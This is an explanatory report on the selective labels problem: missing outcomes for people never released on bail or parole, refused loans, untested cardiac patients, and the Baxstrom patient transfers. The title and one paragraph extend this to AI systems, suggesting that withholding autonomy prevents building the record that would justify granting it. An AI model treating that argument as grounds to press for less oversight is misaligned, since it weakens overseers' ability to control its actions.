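# The Selective Labels Problem: Missing Evidence on People Never Released and AI Systems Never Given Autonomy

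## What a release decision reveals and what it hides

The selective labels problem is a gap in evidence that arises when a decision determines whether anyone will see the outcome the decision-maker was trying to predict. The usual example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on whether the defendant seems likely to miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. If the judge releases the defendant, what the defendant does next shows whether the prediction was right, but a detained defendant has almost no opportunity to do either, so nobody finds out. Parole boards, which decide whether prisoners may serve the last part of a sentence outside prison, face the same limit, as do psychiatrists who confine patients as dangerous.

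In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a statistical model has to predict. Labels are selective when they exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors, introduced the term and a way of testing prediction models that uses differences in leniency between judges. Lawyers and criminologists had described the problem decades earlier.

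### One thousand decisions

Suppose a court considers 1,000 people for release. The judges release 600 and detain the other 400. Of those released, 120 fail, meaning they do something a judge fears after release, such as committing a new crime or missing a court date. Each of the 1,000 people belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the judge released them and whether they would fail if released.

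| | Would fail if released | Would not fail if released | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 120 (false negatives) | 480 (rightly released) | 600 |
| Detained | unknown (rightly detained) | unknown (false positives) | 400 |

The court can fill the upper row from its own files. The 120 are false negatives, people whom a judge released as safe and who then failed. In the lower row the court knows only the total. Some of the 400 would have failed if released. The others are false positives, people whom a judge detained as dangerous but who would not have failed. The court cannot tell which people are false positives, because it could have found out only by releasing them.

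So the only errors a court can see are false negatives, people it released who then failed, whether its judges lean toward release or detention. Suppose two courts each detain 400 people and release 600, of whom 120 fail. In the first court, the judges choose no better than at random, so the detained people would fail at the same 20 per cent rate as the released ones. That means 80 of the 400 would fail if released, and the other 320 are detained needlessly. In the second, the judges are skilled, and 300 of the 400 would fail if released, so 100 are detained needlessly. The two courts have the same records, which are consistent with any number of failures among the detained, from none to all 400.

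Even the rate at which a court misses dangerous people can't be calculated from observed outcomes. The false negatives can be counted, but the rate also requires the total number of people who would fail, including the detained people in the lower row. Both courts released 120 people who would fail, but that was 60 per cent of the 200 such people before the unskilled court and 29 per cent of the 420 before the skilled court.

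D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a notation for this from the statistician Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues. Each case has a decision D, equal to 0 for release and 1 for detention, and a value Y(0), equal to 1 if the person would fail after release and 0 if not. Everyone has a value of Y(0), including people who are detained, but the court observes it only when D = 0. A false positive is a case with D = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The notation is valid only if a person's conduct after release depends on the decision in their own case, and not on how the judge reached it or on decisions about other people. A court that released all 400 at once might violate this assumption, for instance by overloading the officers who supervise people on bail.

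### Who gets the blame

A judge who released one of the 120 may read about it in a newspaper, but if a judge detained a false positive, neither the judge nor the press nor the voters will hear of the mistake. In *Towards More Rational Decisions on Criminals*, a lecture for the Economic and Social Research Institute in Dublin, the American sociologist Daniel Glaser (1983) argued that officials therefore become as cautious as their circumstances permit, since they are blamed when a released offender commits a serious crime but not when they confine someone who would have committed no offence. In his account, crowding limits this caution, because officials also face complaints once prisons overflow. Leniency, the share of cases that a judge or board releases, can therefore depend more on the number of cells than on any evidence about the people in them.

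Glaser took his illustration from medicine. Around 1930 the New York City Board of Health had physicians examine 1,000 twelve-year-old schoolchildren. Of these, 611 had already had their tonsils removed, and the physicians recommended the operation for 45 per cent of the rest. Other physicians, who did not know of the earlier verdict, then examined the 215 children passed as healthy and recommended the operation for 46 per cent. A third group examined the remaining 116 and recommended it for 44 per cent. Doctors heard complaints when a child whose tonsils they had left alone got an infection, but not when the infection followed an operation. The steady rate is hard to explain by the state of the children's throats, but it does not prove that fear of blame was the cause. Glaser acknowledged that nobody had run an identical experiment on judges.

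The argument is at least fourteen years older than his lecture. In March 1969 the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz wrote in The New York Review of Books about President Nixon's proposal to let courts detain defendants before trial if they were judged dangerous. He pointed out that psychiatrists who confine patients almost never learn when they have wrongly predicted violence, but almost always learn when they have wrongly predicted non-violence, often from the headlines. He expected the same of judges, and wrote that preventive detention "always seems to be working well, even when it is performing dismally".

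Dershowitz also predicted that judges would keep widening the class of people they detain, because most of the errors that come to their notice are releases that went wrong. The imaginary court's files contain nothing that would correct this tendency. Suppose the court reacts to its 120 failures by detaining 100 more people, 30 of whom would have failed. Visible failures drop from 120 to 90, and the failure rate among released people drops from 20 to 18 per cent. The policy looks successful, but it has also added 70 false positives, and nobody can identify them. Dershowitz thought that experience doesn't help either. He recalled an experiment in which the psychologist Thorndike had a blindfolded student throw darts at a board and never told him where they landed. The student's aim did not improve.

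Dershowitz's only evidence from more than one judge was a study of two trial judges in the District of Columbia, which a Senate subcommittee had considered. The tough judge detained 144 of 285 defendants, and 12 of the 141 released defendants faced new charges before trial. The lenient judge detained 46 of 226, and 16 of the 180 released defendants faced new charges. Dershowitz concluded that the tough judge confined almost a hundred more people to prevent about four crimes, but he was comparing raw counts from caseloads of different sizes. At the lenient judge's rates, a caseload of 285 would have produced about 86 fewer detentions and eight more charges. The gap is still wide, but we can use it to draw conclusions about the detained people only if the two judges saw similar defendants, and Dershowitz offered no evidence that they did. He wanted Congress to wait until someone had tested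 the criteria for detention, and suggested doing so by releasing a random half of the people whom judges selected for detention under them.

By the late 1970s, researchers treated the missing feedback as a standard explanation for bad forecasts. In *Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, the psychologist John Monahan (1978) reviewed eight research efforts, found that violence was greatly overpredicted, and listed seven factors that might explain this. The first was the lack of corrective feedback, which he credited to Dershowitz's work of 1970, the year of the article *The Law of Dangerousness*. The second was that only false negatives bring bad publicity.

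These were hypotheses, and another item on Monahan's list, the rarity of violence, can produce many false positives even when forecasters don't fear blame. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 would commit a violent crime, and that a forecaster flags 15 of them and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 980. Of the 113 people flagged, 98 are false positives. A judge with the same accuracy, no fear of blame and complete feedback would also wrongly flag 98 people, but the feedback would reveal those errors.

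### Risk tools built on release records

A statistical risk tool might seem to solve this problem, since it has no career at stake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60 per cent of Americans live in jurisdictions that use such tools in pretrial decisions. Illinois had used prediction tables in its parole system since 1933, according to *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (von Hirsch, 1972). An official at each major prison used a table of parole outcomes to tell the board what percentage of people in each applicant's class would probably violate their parole.

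A table of parole outcomes can contain only people who got parole, and the same limit applies to a modern tool fitted to court records. Suppose 200 of the imaginary court's 1,000 defendants have three or more earlier arrests, and the tool's developers know nothing else about them. The judges released 50 of the 200, and 15 of those failed, so the tool puts the risk for anyone with three or more earlier arrests at 30 per cent. Whether that figure is right for the 150 people the judges detained depends on the judges' reasons. If they had seen defendants threaten witnesses in the corridor, the detained people are a worse risk than their files suggest, and 30 per cent is too low. If they were reacting to clothes or an accent, 30 per cent may be about right.

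Statisticians call facts unobservables when the decision-maker used them but they are missing from the recorded data. Recording them all would not fully solve the problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even without unobservables. A common correction gives extra weight to released people who resemble the detained ones, which is impossible if judges never release anyone of that kind.

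How much this matters for a judge is in dispute. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) criticises tools that predict rare violence but defends the use of released defendants' records. It argues that a judge wants to know how likely violence is if this defendant goes free, given the information at hand, and that re-arrest rates among released defendants estimate that probability. The defence works for defendants like those judges already release. For the 150, it assumes that released defendants' records apply to them, which is the point at issue. The paper itself grants that released people are plausibly safer and that applying a tool more widely takes further assumptions.

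The paper also argues that the tools' proponents face a dilemma. If detained defendants are far more dangerous than released ones, then judges are already finding the dangerous people without a tool. And if a tool cannot beat judges on released defendants, where anyone can check the results, we have little reason to trust it on detained ones. This is a fair challenge to a weak tool. It does not apply to a tool that beats judges on released defendants, but that success still does not establish how the tool would do on the 400.

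### Refused loans and untested patients

D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate decisions on very small loans. Its records held repayment data only for loans that human officers had approved. He could check the model when it would have refused one of these loans, because the borrower had either repaid or defaulted. He couldn't check it when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, because there was no loan to repay. Similarly, researchers can use bail records to test a tool's advice to detain some of the 600 released defendants, but not its advice to release some of the 400 detained ones, which matters most to reformers who want smaller jail populations. In lending, as in bail, the visible and invisible errors harm different people. The lender loses money on defaults, which appear in the records, while mistaken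 refusals, which don't, harm applicants who would have repaid.

Doctors can confirm some heart conditions only by an invasive procedure, so patients who are never sent for it have no confirmed diagnosis either way. Medical statisticians have long called the resulting distortion verification bias. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, measured how severe it can be. They trained three models to predict from a patient's electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) whether the patient would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The training data included only patients who had undergone the procedure.

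Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the bad outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among tested patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, where the outcome was a serious cardiac event in the next 30 days, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues' explanation starts with patients whose electrocardiogram looks normal. Doctors send them for the procedure only when something else is alarming, such as their symptoms or a blood test, and many turn out to be ill. Normal recordings are therefore associated with disease within the tested group. A model fitted to that group can treat a normal recording as a danger sign, when for everyone else it indicates lower risk. Part of the drop may come from the change of outcome, since not every missed heart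 condition leads to an event within 30 days. But the comparison was possible only because untested patients went home, where some of them fell ill and came to notice. Detained defendants do not go home, so courts cannot learn about the 400 in this way.

An AI system that has never had autonomy, meaning permission to act without a person approving each step, likewise has no record of how it behaves with autonomy. People who withhold autonomy may therefore be preventing the system from building the record they would need to justify granting it.

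## What theory says about people who are never released

Economists can't determine what the example court's 400 detained people would have done if released. They can work out how much of any claim about these people depends on the court's files and how much depends on an assumption, and for some of the 400, the claim depends entirely on the assumption.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe the problem with three symbols. Y* is a person's true outcome, with 1 for failure, and is the same quantity as Y(0) in D'Amour's notation. D is again the decision, but with the coding reversed, so that 1 now means release and 0 means detention. Y is the outcome in the file:

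Y = D × Y*

Y equals Y* for a released person (D = 1) and is 0 for a detained person (D = 0), whatever Y* is. The file therefore has the same zero for a man who went home and kept every court date as for a man who never left the jail. Anyone who treats every zero as a success will count 120 failures among 1,000 people and report a failure rate of 12 per cent.

### From 12 to 52 per cent

If the court released everyone, the failure rate would combine the people it already releases with the people it now detains, each weighted by their share of the total:

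P(Y* = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 0)

The vertical bar means "among". Three of the four quantities on the right are in the files. The court releases 0.6 of defendants and detains 0.4, and 0.2 of those released fail. The fourth quantity, the failure rate q that the detained people would have had if released, is missing. The overall rate is therefore 0.12 + 0.4q. Since q is a proportion between 0 and 1, the overall rate must lie between 12 and 52 per cent. Economists call such limits bounds, and Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds in papers from 1989 onwards.

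| Assumption about the 400 detained people | Would fail if released | Failure rate if the court released everyone | False positives | Share of all would-be failures that the judges released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None would fail | 0 | 12% | 400 | 100% |
| They resemble the released | 80 | 20% | 320 | 60% |
| They are twice as risky | 160 | 28% | 240 | 43% |
| All would fail | 400 | 52% | 0 | 23% |

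The range is 40 points wide because the court detains 40 per cent of defendants. A court that detained 5 per cent would have a range of 5 points without any assumptions, so courts that detain more people know less about their own mistakes.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 that Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025) analysed in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*. Judges released 69.7 per cent of Black defendants, and 22.9 per cent of all Black defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again before trial. Under universal release, that rate would therefore lie between 22.9 and 53.2 per cent. Judges released 76.5 per cent of white defendants, and 20.6 per cent of all white defendants had one of these outcomes, so the range is 20.6 to 44.1 per cent. Also comparing lenient judges with strict ones narrowed the ranges to 32.3–43.5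 per cent for Black defendants and 28.1–39.2 per cent for white defendants.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The most convenient assumption is that the files contain everything that drove the decisions. Detained people would then fail at the same rate as released people with similar files. Statisticians call this missing at random. The overall failure rate under this assumption is not quite the 20 per cent in the table, because detained people's files differ from released people's. Among released defendants, 30 per cent of those with three or more earlier arrests failed, compared with 19 per cent of the rest. Applying these rates to the 150 and 250 detained people in the same two groups gives an overall rate of about 21 per cent.

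The missing-at-random assumption fails when judges use facts that nobody recorded. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as examples of such "soft information". As with the skilled and unskilled courts, we can't tell from the files whether this has happened. Bail judges don't decide by a lottery with recorded odds, which would guarantee that the assumption holds.

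Even complete records are not enough without overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of release. The usual correction weights each released person by 1/p, where p is the chance that judges release someone of that kind. If judges release one in ten people of a given kind, each released person stands for ten. If they release one in a thousand, each stands for a thousand, and one person's conduct can greatly change the estimate. If they release none, the records contain no post-release outcomes for that kind of person.

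Overlap can fail because of the law as well as judges' habits. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where defendants may be ineligible for pretrial release after an arrest for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order. A statistical model will still produce a risk score for such a defendant, but the score is extrapolated from other kinds of people.

Rambachan and colleagues offer a middle way between assuming that unobservables don't matter and assuming nothing. For each kind of case, they define a gap, which is the failure rate detained people would have had if released minus the failure rate of released people with the same recorded facts. Assuming the gap is zero everywhere is the missing-at-random assumption. Allowing it to take any arithmetically possible value gives Manski's worst-case range. Between these extremes, the researcher sets a limit on the gap,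 for example by assuming that detained people would be at most Γ times as likely to fail as similar released people.

For the court as a whole, the formula gives 12 per cent plus 8 per cent times Γ. If the detained are between one and two times as risky as the released, the overall rate lies between 20 and 28 per cent. For the 200 defendants with three or more arrests, the same assumption gives a range of 30 to 52.5 per cent, which is nearly three times as wide because judges detained three quarters of that group.

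Court records don't contain Γ, so the analyst has to choose it, and can choose a value that gives the answer they want. A more honest approach is to start from a conclusion and work out which values of Γ would support it. A city might accept universal release if the failure rate stayed below 30 per cent. In the example court, the rate would stay below 30 per cent as long as Γ was under 2.25. People who know the court can then at least discuss whether detained defendants are more than 2.25 times as risky as released ones.

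Rambachan and colleagues did something similar with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unobservables, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how strong the influence of unobservables would have to be to erase that difference, and left readers to judge whether an influence that strong was plausible.

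A substitute outcome recorded for everyone can also narrow the gap in evidence. For example, lenders may be able to see whether a person they refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card. This helps only if card defaults predict mortgage defaults as well for refused applicants as for accepted ones, which nobody can check. For detained defendants, a substitute is hard to find because jail records cover only their time in jail.

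### Why more files don't help

Now suppose that 100 of the 400 detained people are a never-released group, because they face charges on which no judge in this court ever grants release. Whether all 100 would fail if released or none would, D is 0 for each of them, so Y is also 0 and the data are the same. After ten years the court has records on 1,000 such people, and Y is still 0 for all of them. Liu, Molinari and Velez state the general result: if nothing restricts how judges choose, any failure probabilities from 0 to 1 for the missing cases fit the observed data equally well.

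More data helps with kinds of people whom judges rarely release, but not with kinds they never release, because those cases yield no outcomes however many there are. If judges release one in a thousand people of some kind, a million cases of that kind yield a thousand outcomes.

Adding judges doesn't solve the problem if they all refuse to release the same people. Kolesár and colleagues imagine two judges, one releasing 10 per cent of defendants and the other 20 per cent, and a rule that the stricter judge must match the more lenient one's release rate. The stricter judge could do so by adding only people whom neither judge had released before. Nobody has seen how these people behave after release, so their failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

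Kolesár and colleagues then tested a quota of this sort on the New York records, requiring the strictest nine tenths of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient tenth. With almost 600,000 cases, their bounds on the failure rate among newly released defendants were 0 to 100 per cent for both Black and white defendants. To narrow the bounds, they had to assume a limit on how often judges disagree about whom to release, which they based on panels of appeal judges in São Paulo. The bail records don't show whether New York bail judges disagree about as often as those appeal judges.

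Some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes would have been. Suppose 200 people were charged with shoplifting. Judges released 150, of whom 10 failed, and detained 50. A risk tool recommends detaining all 200, and a reformer proposes one that recommends releasing all 200. The assumption most favorable to the existing tool is that all 50 detained people would have failed. Even then, it is wrong about the 140 released people who did not fail, while the reformer's tool is wrong about 60 people, the 10 known failures and the 50 assumed ones. If any of the 50 would not have failed, the existing tool makes more errors and the new one makes fewer. So if both kinds of error count equally, the new tool is better regardless of what the 50 would have done.

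Liu, Molinari and Velez prove a general version of this. They compare tools on accuracy for each of two groups and on fairness, measured by how much the share of people who receive each decision differs between the groups. They fill in every missing outcome so that it agrees with the existing tool. If a better tool still exists, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

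The result is strong, but it works best when little evidence is missing. In the shoplifting example, judges had released three quarters of the defendants. If they had released fewer than half, the favourable assumption would always have been enough to defend the existing tool. The theorem also assumes that every kind of case has some recorded outcomes, so it doesn't apply to people who are never released. The paper is a preliminary draft, and applications to real data are still in progress.

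### Treating expert agreement as an outcome

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in missing outcomes where the experts' decisions are nearly certain. They first train a model to predict what the experts decide, which is possible because every case has a decision even when it has no outcome. They then select the cases whose predicted chance of acceptance is below 5 per cent and record the outcome the experts expected as if it had been observed. Finally, they train the risk model on the real and filled-in outcomes together. In a bail court, this would mean recording as failures all defendants whom judges would almost certainly detain.

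They tested the idea on 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, made to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and only investigated reports have a recorded outcome, which is whether authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days. Workers drop a report when they expect no harm, so the filled-in outcome was "no placement". On the real data the method did not change overall accuracy, probably because workers were seldom that predictable about the reports they dropped.

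The method made a large difference on partly artificial data, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues had set the outcome to "no placement" for every report the simulated workers dropped. This shows that the method can pass on what experts know when they are right. It couldn't show whether real experts are right, because the researchers had set the outcomes so that the simulated workers were right about every report they dropped.

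Recording the 100 never-released people as 100 failures assumes an answer to the dispute about the court, because it makes the number of false positives among them zero by definition. A tool trained on those data will rate similar people as near-certain failures, and anyone who checks the judges against the same data will find no mistakes with this group.

When judges all detain the same kind of defendant, they may all have seen a real danger, but they may also have learned the same rule of thumb or feared the same bad publicity. Dershowitz's point about missing feedback applies here, because if every judge wrongly detains these defendants, none of them is released and the mistake is never exposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues' example of consistent bail decisions is defendants who are legally ineligible for release. Judges agree in those cases because the law requires it, so their agreement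 adds no evidence about any particular defendant.

De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared misconceptions and biases to future work. A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), simulated experts who share a bias, with outcomes missing as they would be in practice. Combining expert labels with observed outcomes gave the best predictions in every case "except its failure mode". The researchers could recognise that failure because the simulation included everyone's true outcome, which a court using the method would not have.

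Expert judgement is easier to defend when it is kept clearly separate from observed outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It applies standard accuracy measures to patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. A court could ask a panel to review detained defendants' files, but it would learn only whether other experts agree with its judges.

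### Retraining on the people a tool accepted

Courts and banks usually update their prediction tools with recent cases. If the tool decides whose outcomes become visible, each update uses the outcomes of people the previous version approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study this cycle in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when loan applicants change their finances to improve their credit scores. Earlier work showed that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best for the population it has shaped. That result assumes the lender sees everyone's outcome.

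Valdrighi and colleagues give an example of how badly things can go otherwise, in which the population doesn't react to the model. In lending terms, 90 per cent of applicants are of type A and 10 per cent are of type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. The model gives type B a score of θ and type A a score of −θ, and the lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more. With everyone's outcomes available, the best value of θ is 0, and the lender accepts all applicants.

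Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above 0. It accepts only type B, and all of them repay. Retraining on those loans raises θ to its maximum, because a higher θ fits the type B repayments better and the data contain no type A loans to pull it back down. If the maximum is 5, the model puts the chance of repayment at more than 99 per cent for type B and less than 1 per cent for type A. The lender keeps refusing nine tenths of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and its records show no defaults. The example is deliberately extreme, and a model with more adjustable numbers could treat the two types separately, but it would still have no type A repayments to learn from.

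A similar cycle could enlarge the never-released group in a court. If a tool marks everyone with three or more arrests for detention and the judges follow it, next year's files will contain no outcomes for these people. Overlap held before the court adopted the tool but no longer does, and there are no new cases to correct the 30 per cent estimate.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy that keeps rejected applicants in the training data. The lender specifies a range for each rejected applicant's probability of repayment and trains the model against the worst case in that range. They prove a limit on how far each update can be from the one the lender would have made with everyone's outcomes. The limit grows with the share of people rejected and the width of the ranges. In a lending simulation, the method came close to the results of training with complete outcomes. The lender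 can narrow the ranges over time using outcomes from people it accepted earlier, provided that the link between their features and repayment hasn't shifted too much. It has no such outcomes for kinds of applicants it has never accepted.

### The outcome depends on when release comes

So far this report has treated Y* as fixed for each person, but detention may change how a person would behave after release. Someone who would have kept every court date if released on the day of arrest may lose a job and a flat during four months in jail, then miss one after release. Another person may stop drinking in jail and do better. A detained defendant therefore has a separate value of Y* for each possible release date, and the judge's decision concerned the value for the earliest date.

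Valdrighi and colleagues' framework allows for something close to this, since outcomes in it may depend on the model in use. A decision may affect the outcome by changing a person's recorded circumstances, or it may change the outcome among people whose records look the same. Jail could do either. If a defendant loses his job and his file records it, a model can take that into account. If he falls out with the brother who used to drive him to court, his chance of missing a hearing goes up but his file stays the same.

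Detention can itself change how people behave, which makes it hard to learn about detained people by following them after a later release. Suppose 100 of the 400 detained people would have failed if released at once, but a year in jail raises the number to 140. A researcher who follows all 400 after that year will count 260 false positives, when the true number is 300. If jail had lowered the number of failures to 60, the researcher would count 340. People released later also have less time to fail before trial. If trial is six months after arrest, a defendant released on the day of arrest has six months in which to miss a hearing or be arrested again, while one released after five months has one.

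## Releases forced by courts and legal change

Occasionally a court ruling or a change in the law frees people whom officials had meant to keep. If a higher court ordered the example court to release all 400 of its detained defendants, the missing failure rate q could soon be measured. It would cover even the 100 whom no judge there ever releases, because the judges would have no choice. Real rulings rarely free everyone they apply to, and they usually come years after the decision to confine people. But the releases they force are still the most direct evidence available on what people like the 100 do once freed.

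### Baxstrom v. Herold

In October 1958 the police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom, a 41-year-old man with epilepsy, for assault. A court sentenced him to at most three years in prison. In June 1961 officials decided he was mentally ill and moved him to Dannemora State Hospital, which the state's prison department ran for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended that December, but the hospital kept him. Psychiatrists from the Department of Mental Hygiene, which ran New York's ordinary "civil" mental hospitals, said he was too dangerous for one.

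Baxstrom wrote his own petition in May 1962, and the United States Supreme Court ruled for him in February 1966. Other people facing commitment in New York could ask for a jury trial, and a court had to decide whether they were dangerous enough for a prison-run hospital. The justices held that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the law by withholding both safeguards because he was at the end of a prison term. The ruling concerned procedure, and it applied to everyone held in the same way, whether or not they were dangerous.

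A month later the state began moving 967 patients from Dannemora and from Matteawan, its other hospital for the "criminally insane", to 18 civil hospitals. Baxstrom got his jury trial, and the jury found that he did not need to stay in hospital. He left in May 1966, moved to Baltimore and died there in June during a series of seizures.

Staff at the civil hospitals had feared the new patients. The sociologist Henry Steadman, who worked for the Department of Mental Hygiene, began tracing them in 1970. Steadman (1973) reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that four and a half years after the transfers, half were still in civil hospitals, a third were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. Only 26 of the 967, or 2.7 per cent, had ever returned to Dannemora or Matteawan.

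That figure is very low for a group that, as Steadman later wrote, people had considered among the most dangerous mental patients. But it counts only patients whom officials chose to send back, so it could miss a patient who hit a nurse or robbed a shop. Steadman also coded detailed records for 246 patients, a random sample of 199 men and all 47 women. One in five had some record of assault over the four years, mostly inside the civil hospitals.

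Of the 246 people, 121 lived in the community at some point, for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them (17 per cent) on 54 charges in total. Courts convicted nine (7 per cent) on 17 counts, only three of which were felonies: a grand larceny, a weapons offence and a robbery.

Steadman also compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 patients whom the two prison-run hospitals had transferred with their psychiatrists' approval in the two years before the ruling. Over four years, 6 per cent of the approved patients had a recorded assault, against 20 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. Among those who reached the community, police arrested 12 per cent of the approved patients and 17 per cent of the Baxstrom patients. So the hospitals had held back a somewhat more troublesome group. But the approved men were older, with an average age of 58 against 48, and the doctors may have done little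 more than transfer the oldest men first.

### Holding 36 patients to stop 11

In 1974 Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza returned to the records to see whether anyone could have identified the violent patients in advance. They used 98 released patients instead of 121. These were probably the men, since about half of all the patients reached the community and half of the 199 sampled men is about 98. The other 23 would then be women. The number of people arrested falls only from 21 to 20 in the smaller group, but the number convicted rises from nine to eleven, so the two counts can't have used exactly the same records.

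Steadman and Cocozza also changed the definition of failure to violence against other people, such as assault, robbery or rape, whether it led to an arrest or to a return to hospital. Half of the convictions were for public drunkenness, disorderly conduct or vagrancy, which are too minor to justify years of confinement. Some patients had also gone back to hospital, without being arrested, for attacks much like those for which police had arrested others. Under the new definition, 14 of the 98 were violent. Police had arrested only seven of them, so arrest records alone would have missed half.

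A patient's age and criminal record turned out to be useful for identifying high-risk patients. Steadman's team had devised a score from 0 to 15 to summarise the criminal record, with points for such things as a juvenile record, earlier violent convictions and the seriousness of the latest offence. The high-risk group was patients under 50 who scored 5 or more.

| | Violent after release | Not violent | Total |
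| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 11 | 25 | 36 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 59 | 62 |
| Total | 14 | 84 | 98 |

If the state had released all 98 patients, it would have made 14 errors, all false negatives. If it had held the 36 high-risk patients and released the rest, it would have prevented violence by 11 of those 14 but made 28 errors, of which three were false negatives and 25 were false positives. Holding all 98, which is close to what New York had been doing, would have produced 84 false positives.

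Counting errors this way treats a needless confinement as being as bad as a violent release. Holding the 36 is better than releasing everyone if one violent release is as bad as three needless confinements, but worse if it is only as bad as two. The break-even ratio is about 2.3 (25 divided by 11), and data on patients cannot settle whether a legislature should weigh a violent release above or below it. For the other 62 patients, preventing violence by three people would have meant holding 59 others, or about 20 for each of the three.

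The 25 to 11 ratio probably makes the rule look more accurate than it is. Steadman and Cocozza tried many facts about the patients, kept the two that worked and set the cut-offs where they best divided these 98 people. A rule fitted that way usually does worse on new people. Steadman had already had similar trouble predicting which patients would go back to Dannemora or Matteawan. The 26 who did were younger than the rest and had worse criminal records, yet more than 90 per cent of the patients who scored 9 or higher on his scale never went back.

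### Who got out, and when

The patients had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane before the transfers, and their average age was by then 47. The Baxstrom figures therefore describe release in middle age after long confinement, and don't show what the same people would have done if New York had released them at 33. The felony defendants Steadman was studying by 1973 had an average age of 30, and he thought the Baxstrom patients represented long-stay patients in old state hospitals better than they represented new arrivals.

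The ruling only moved patients to civil hospitals, where staff made a further selection by deciding whom to discharge. About half of the sampled patients, 125 people, never reached the community. The arrest rate for the whole sample could therefore be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of those 125 would have been arrested, to 59 per cent, if all of them would have been.

The true rate is unlikely to be near 59 per cent, because the civil hospitals don't seem to have chosen whom to release mainly on safety. Steadman found that patients with a record of assault in hospital were released almost as often as the others, and that it mattered more whether someone outside had kept up an interest in them. But that support, such as a sister offering a room, may also make it easier to stay out of trouble, so the 17 per cent could still be too low for patients who had no one outside.

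Pennsylvania provides a better test because more of its patients got out. In 1971 a federal court ruled in *Dixon v. Attorney General* that the state had been holding patients unlawfully at the maximum-security Farview State Hospital, and the state moved 586 of them to civil hospitals. The sociologists Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed them for up to four years. Roughly three quarters reached the community, and about 14 per cent of those injured or attacked someone. Even if every patient who never reached the community would have been violent there, the rate for the whole group would have been a little over a third.

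### Had anyone predicted violence?

In their 1974 book *Careers of the Criminally Insane*, Steadman and Cocozza concluded that psychiatrists had been far too cautious. The psychiatrist Abraham Halpern attacked the book in a review for a journal of psychiatry and law. He agreed that the patients were not very dangerous, but objected that dangerousness had never been the reason for keeping them.

According to Halpern, Dannemora kept prisoners for as long as it considered them mentally ill. Its staff had recommended 222 patients for transfer by May 1965, well before the ruling, but only two had moved by that August. The Department of Mental Hygiene had rejected the others as "objectionable", a decision made by an administrator. Halpern also noted that Dannemora released 21 patients in 1960, 118 in 1962 and 14 in 1965. He suspected that the jump came from fear of publicity after a 1961 state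 ruling let such patients challenge their detention in court.

In their reply, *Comments on the Review by Abraham L. Halpern, M.D.* (1976), Steadman and Cocozza cited a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion, in which New York's lawyer told the justices that the state had to find a patient currently dangerous before keeping him at Dannemora. They also said they had found no significant differences in behaviour between patients from the two hospitals, which Halpern had accused them of mixing together improperly. The second answer is convincing, but the first is weaker, because a lawyer's description of the rules is poor evidence of what happened on the wards. The 222 recommendations suggest that the doctors were more willing to let people go than the book acknowledged.

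Much of the later use of Baxstrom depends on this dispute. Steadman himself called the psychiatrists' predictions "implicit", and by the end of the 1970s accounts of the research listed the lack of any explicit prediction as a limitation. If no doctor had forecast violence by particular patients, their peaceful lives after release show only that New York was confining people who turned out to be mostly harmless, not that any forecast was wrong.

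Steadman and Cocozza then studied cases in which psychiatrists had recorded forecasts. Two psychiatrists examined each of 257 New York felony defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial, and judged about 60 per cent of them dangerous. Among the defendants who were released, police arrested 14 per cent of those judged dangerous for violent offences over three years, and 16 per cent of the others. The forecasts were no better than chance, but the comparison leaves out anyone the hospitals kept.

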